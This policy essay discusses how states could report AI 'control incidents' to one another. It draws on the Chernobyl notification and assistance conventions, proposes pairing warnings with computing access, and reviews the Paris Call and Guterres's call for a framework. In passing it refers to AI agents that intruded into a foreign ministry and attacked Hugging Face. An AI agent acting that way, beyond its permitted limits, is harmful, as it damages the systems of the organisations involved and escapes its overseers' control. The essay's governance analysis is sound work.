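Under the SCO wording, unlike the others, a government that reported an AI agent's intrusion into a foreign ministry might appear to be confessing to an attack. The agreement would need to state that a report is not an admission of state responsibility, and that the reporting state will help trace the cause. Without such a clause, governments could decide that it is safer not to report.

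Sovereignty is easier to accommodate if companies report to their own government and governments report to each other, because no foreign inspector has to enter a laboratory. But a government can withhold bad news, so affected companies and states should be able to report the same incident independently. Under that rule, Hugging Face, for example, could have started the process without waiting for OpenAI.

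Domestic law can also help define incidents. Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion of California's reporting rules, which cover four categories of risk, and note that New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an incident. The OECD also has an incident taxonomy. An international reporting duty could refer to a short common list and let each country keep its own longer one.

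The civilian limit has a precedent. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states quickly negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires states to report radioactive releases that could cross a border and lets them report weapons accidents voluntarily. China, India, Russia and the United States are parties. An AI agreement could likewise begin with civilian systems and invite voluntary reports about military ones. Swedish instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced anything, but an AI agent's activity may leave no sign that outsiders can see. Reports about AI would therefore depend more heavily on developers' own monitoring.

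### Reporting in exchange for access

On the same day in 1986, states also opened for signature a convention on assistance after a nuclear accident. Pairing warnings with assistance is a good model for the African Union and ASEAN, because most of their members would at first receive many more warnings than they sent.

Under a deal on AI incidents, a country would name a contact point, collect incident reports from banks, ministries and other users, and share them. In return it would receive alerts from the developers' home countries, training for its investigators and computing power to test the models it uses. Xinhua reports that participants in the Barbados summit have already proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors. Reserving part of each pool for safety tests would extend that proposal to loss-of-control risks at little extra cost.

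The United States and China would also benefit. Their laboratories see how a model behaves in testing, but an agent in a Kenyan bank or an Indonesian port may fail in ways that the tests did not cover. Developers of open-weight models are especially likely to miss such failures because they often do not know who is running their models.

The terms would need care, because paying for each report would encourage trivial ones and penalizing countries for having many incidents would encourage concealment. Help should depend on whether a country has a working reporting system, not on what the system finds. Chips would be a poor reward because the United States treats them as a security matter and could withdraw them in an unrelated dispute. Training and remote access to computing power would be less likely to be withdrawn in this way, though they still could be.

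The bargain would address a complaint found in both the development framing and the suspicion of the West, that safety rules restrict poorer countries and give them nothing in return. It would do less to overcome a government's reluctance to let outsiders know what its laboratories are doing.

### The Paris Call and Guterres's request

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which followed a meeting hosted by Emmanuel Macron on 9 November, goes further than most earlier diplomatic texts. Its signatories, several governments and companies, promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering risks from misuse and from "model misalignment, including loss of control". Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The reference to training and internal use would cover the agents that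 attacked Hugging Face. The passage counts as "recognised".

The signatories are more cautious about incidents. In the full text, which appears in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on "AI control incidents" and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. This wording does not oblige them to report incidents. But the phrase "AI control incidents" is useful because it separates these events from ordinary cyberattacks, and future negotiators can reuse it.

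The list of signatories is short, and accounts of it differ. The Dutch government lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), which relies on the Canadian prime minister's office, lists six of these, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also reports that the call is open to new signatories, which may explain the difference.

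Neither list of signatories includes a member of BRICS, the SCO or ASEAN, and Sierra Leone is the only possible signatory from the African Union. South Africa, Kenya, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the Emirates all signed the similar call in September, so they are the obvious governments to ask next. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States took part in the meeting but did not sign, and China did not sign either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so American companies have accepted language that their government has not, although the French safety group CeSIA complains that the call is too weak.

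Two weeks later, at the Barbados summit, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that states should use the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel for this work.

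The timetable is tight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit the request. The Dialogue has one session left under its current mandate, in May 2027, and China will host the BRICS summit the same year. A full framework by November 2027 looks unlikely while the United States rejects global governance of AI. A shared definition of an AI control incident and a list of national contact points would be more realistic, and American officials could accept both without joining a new institution.
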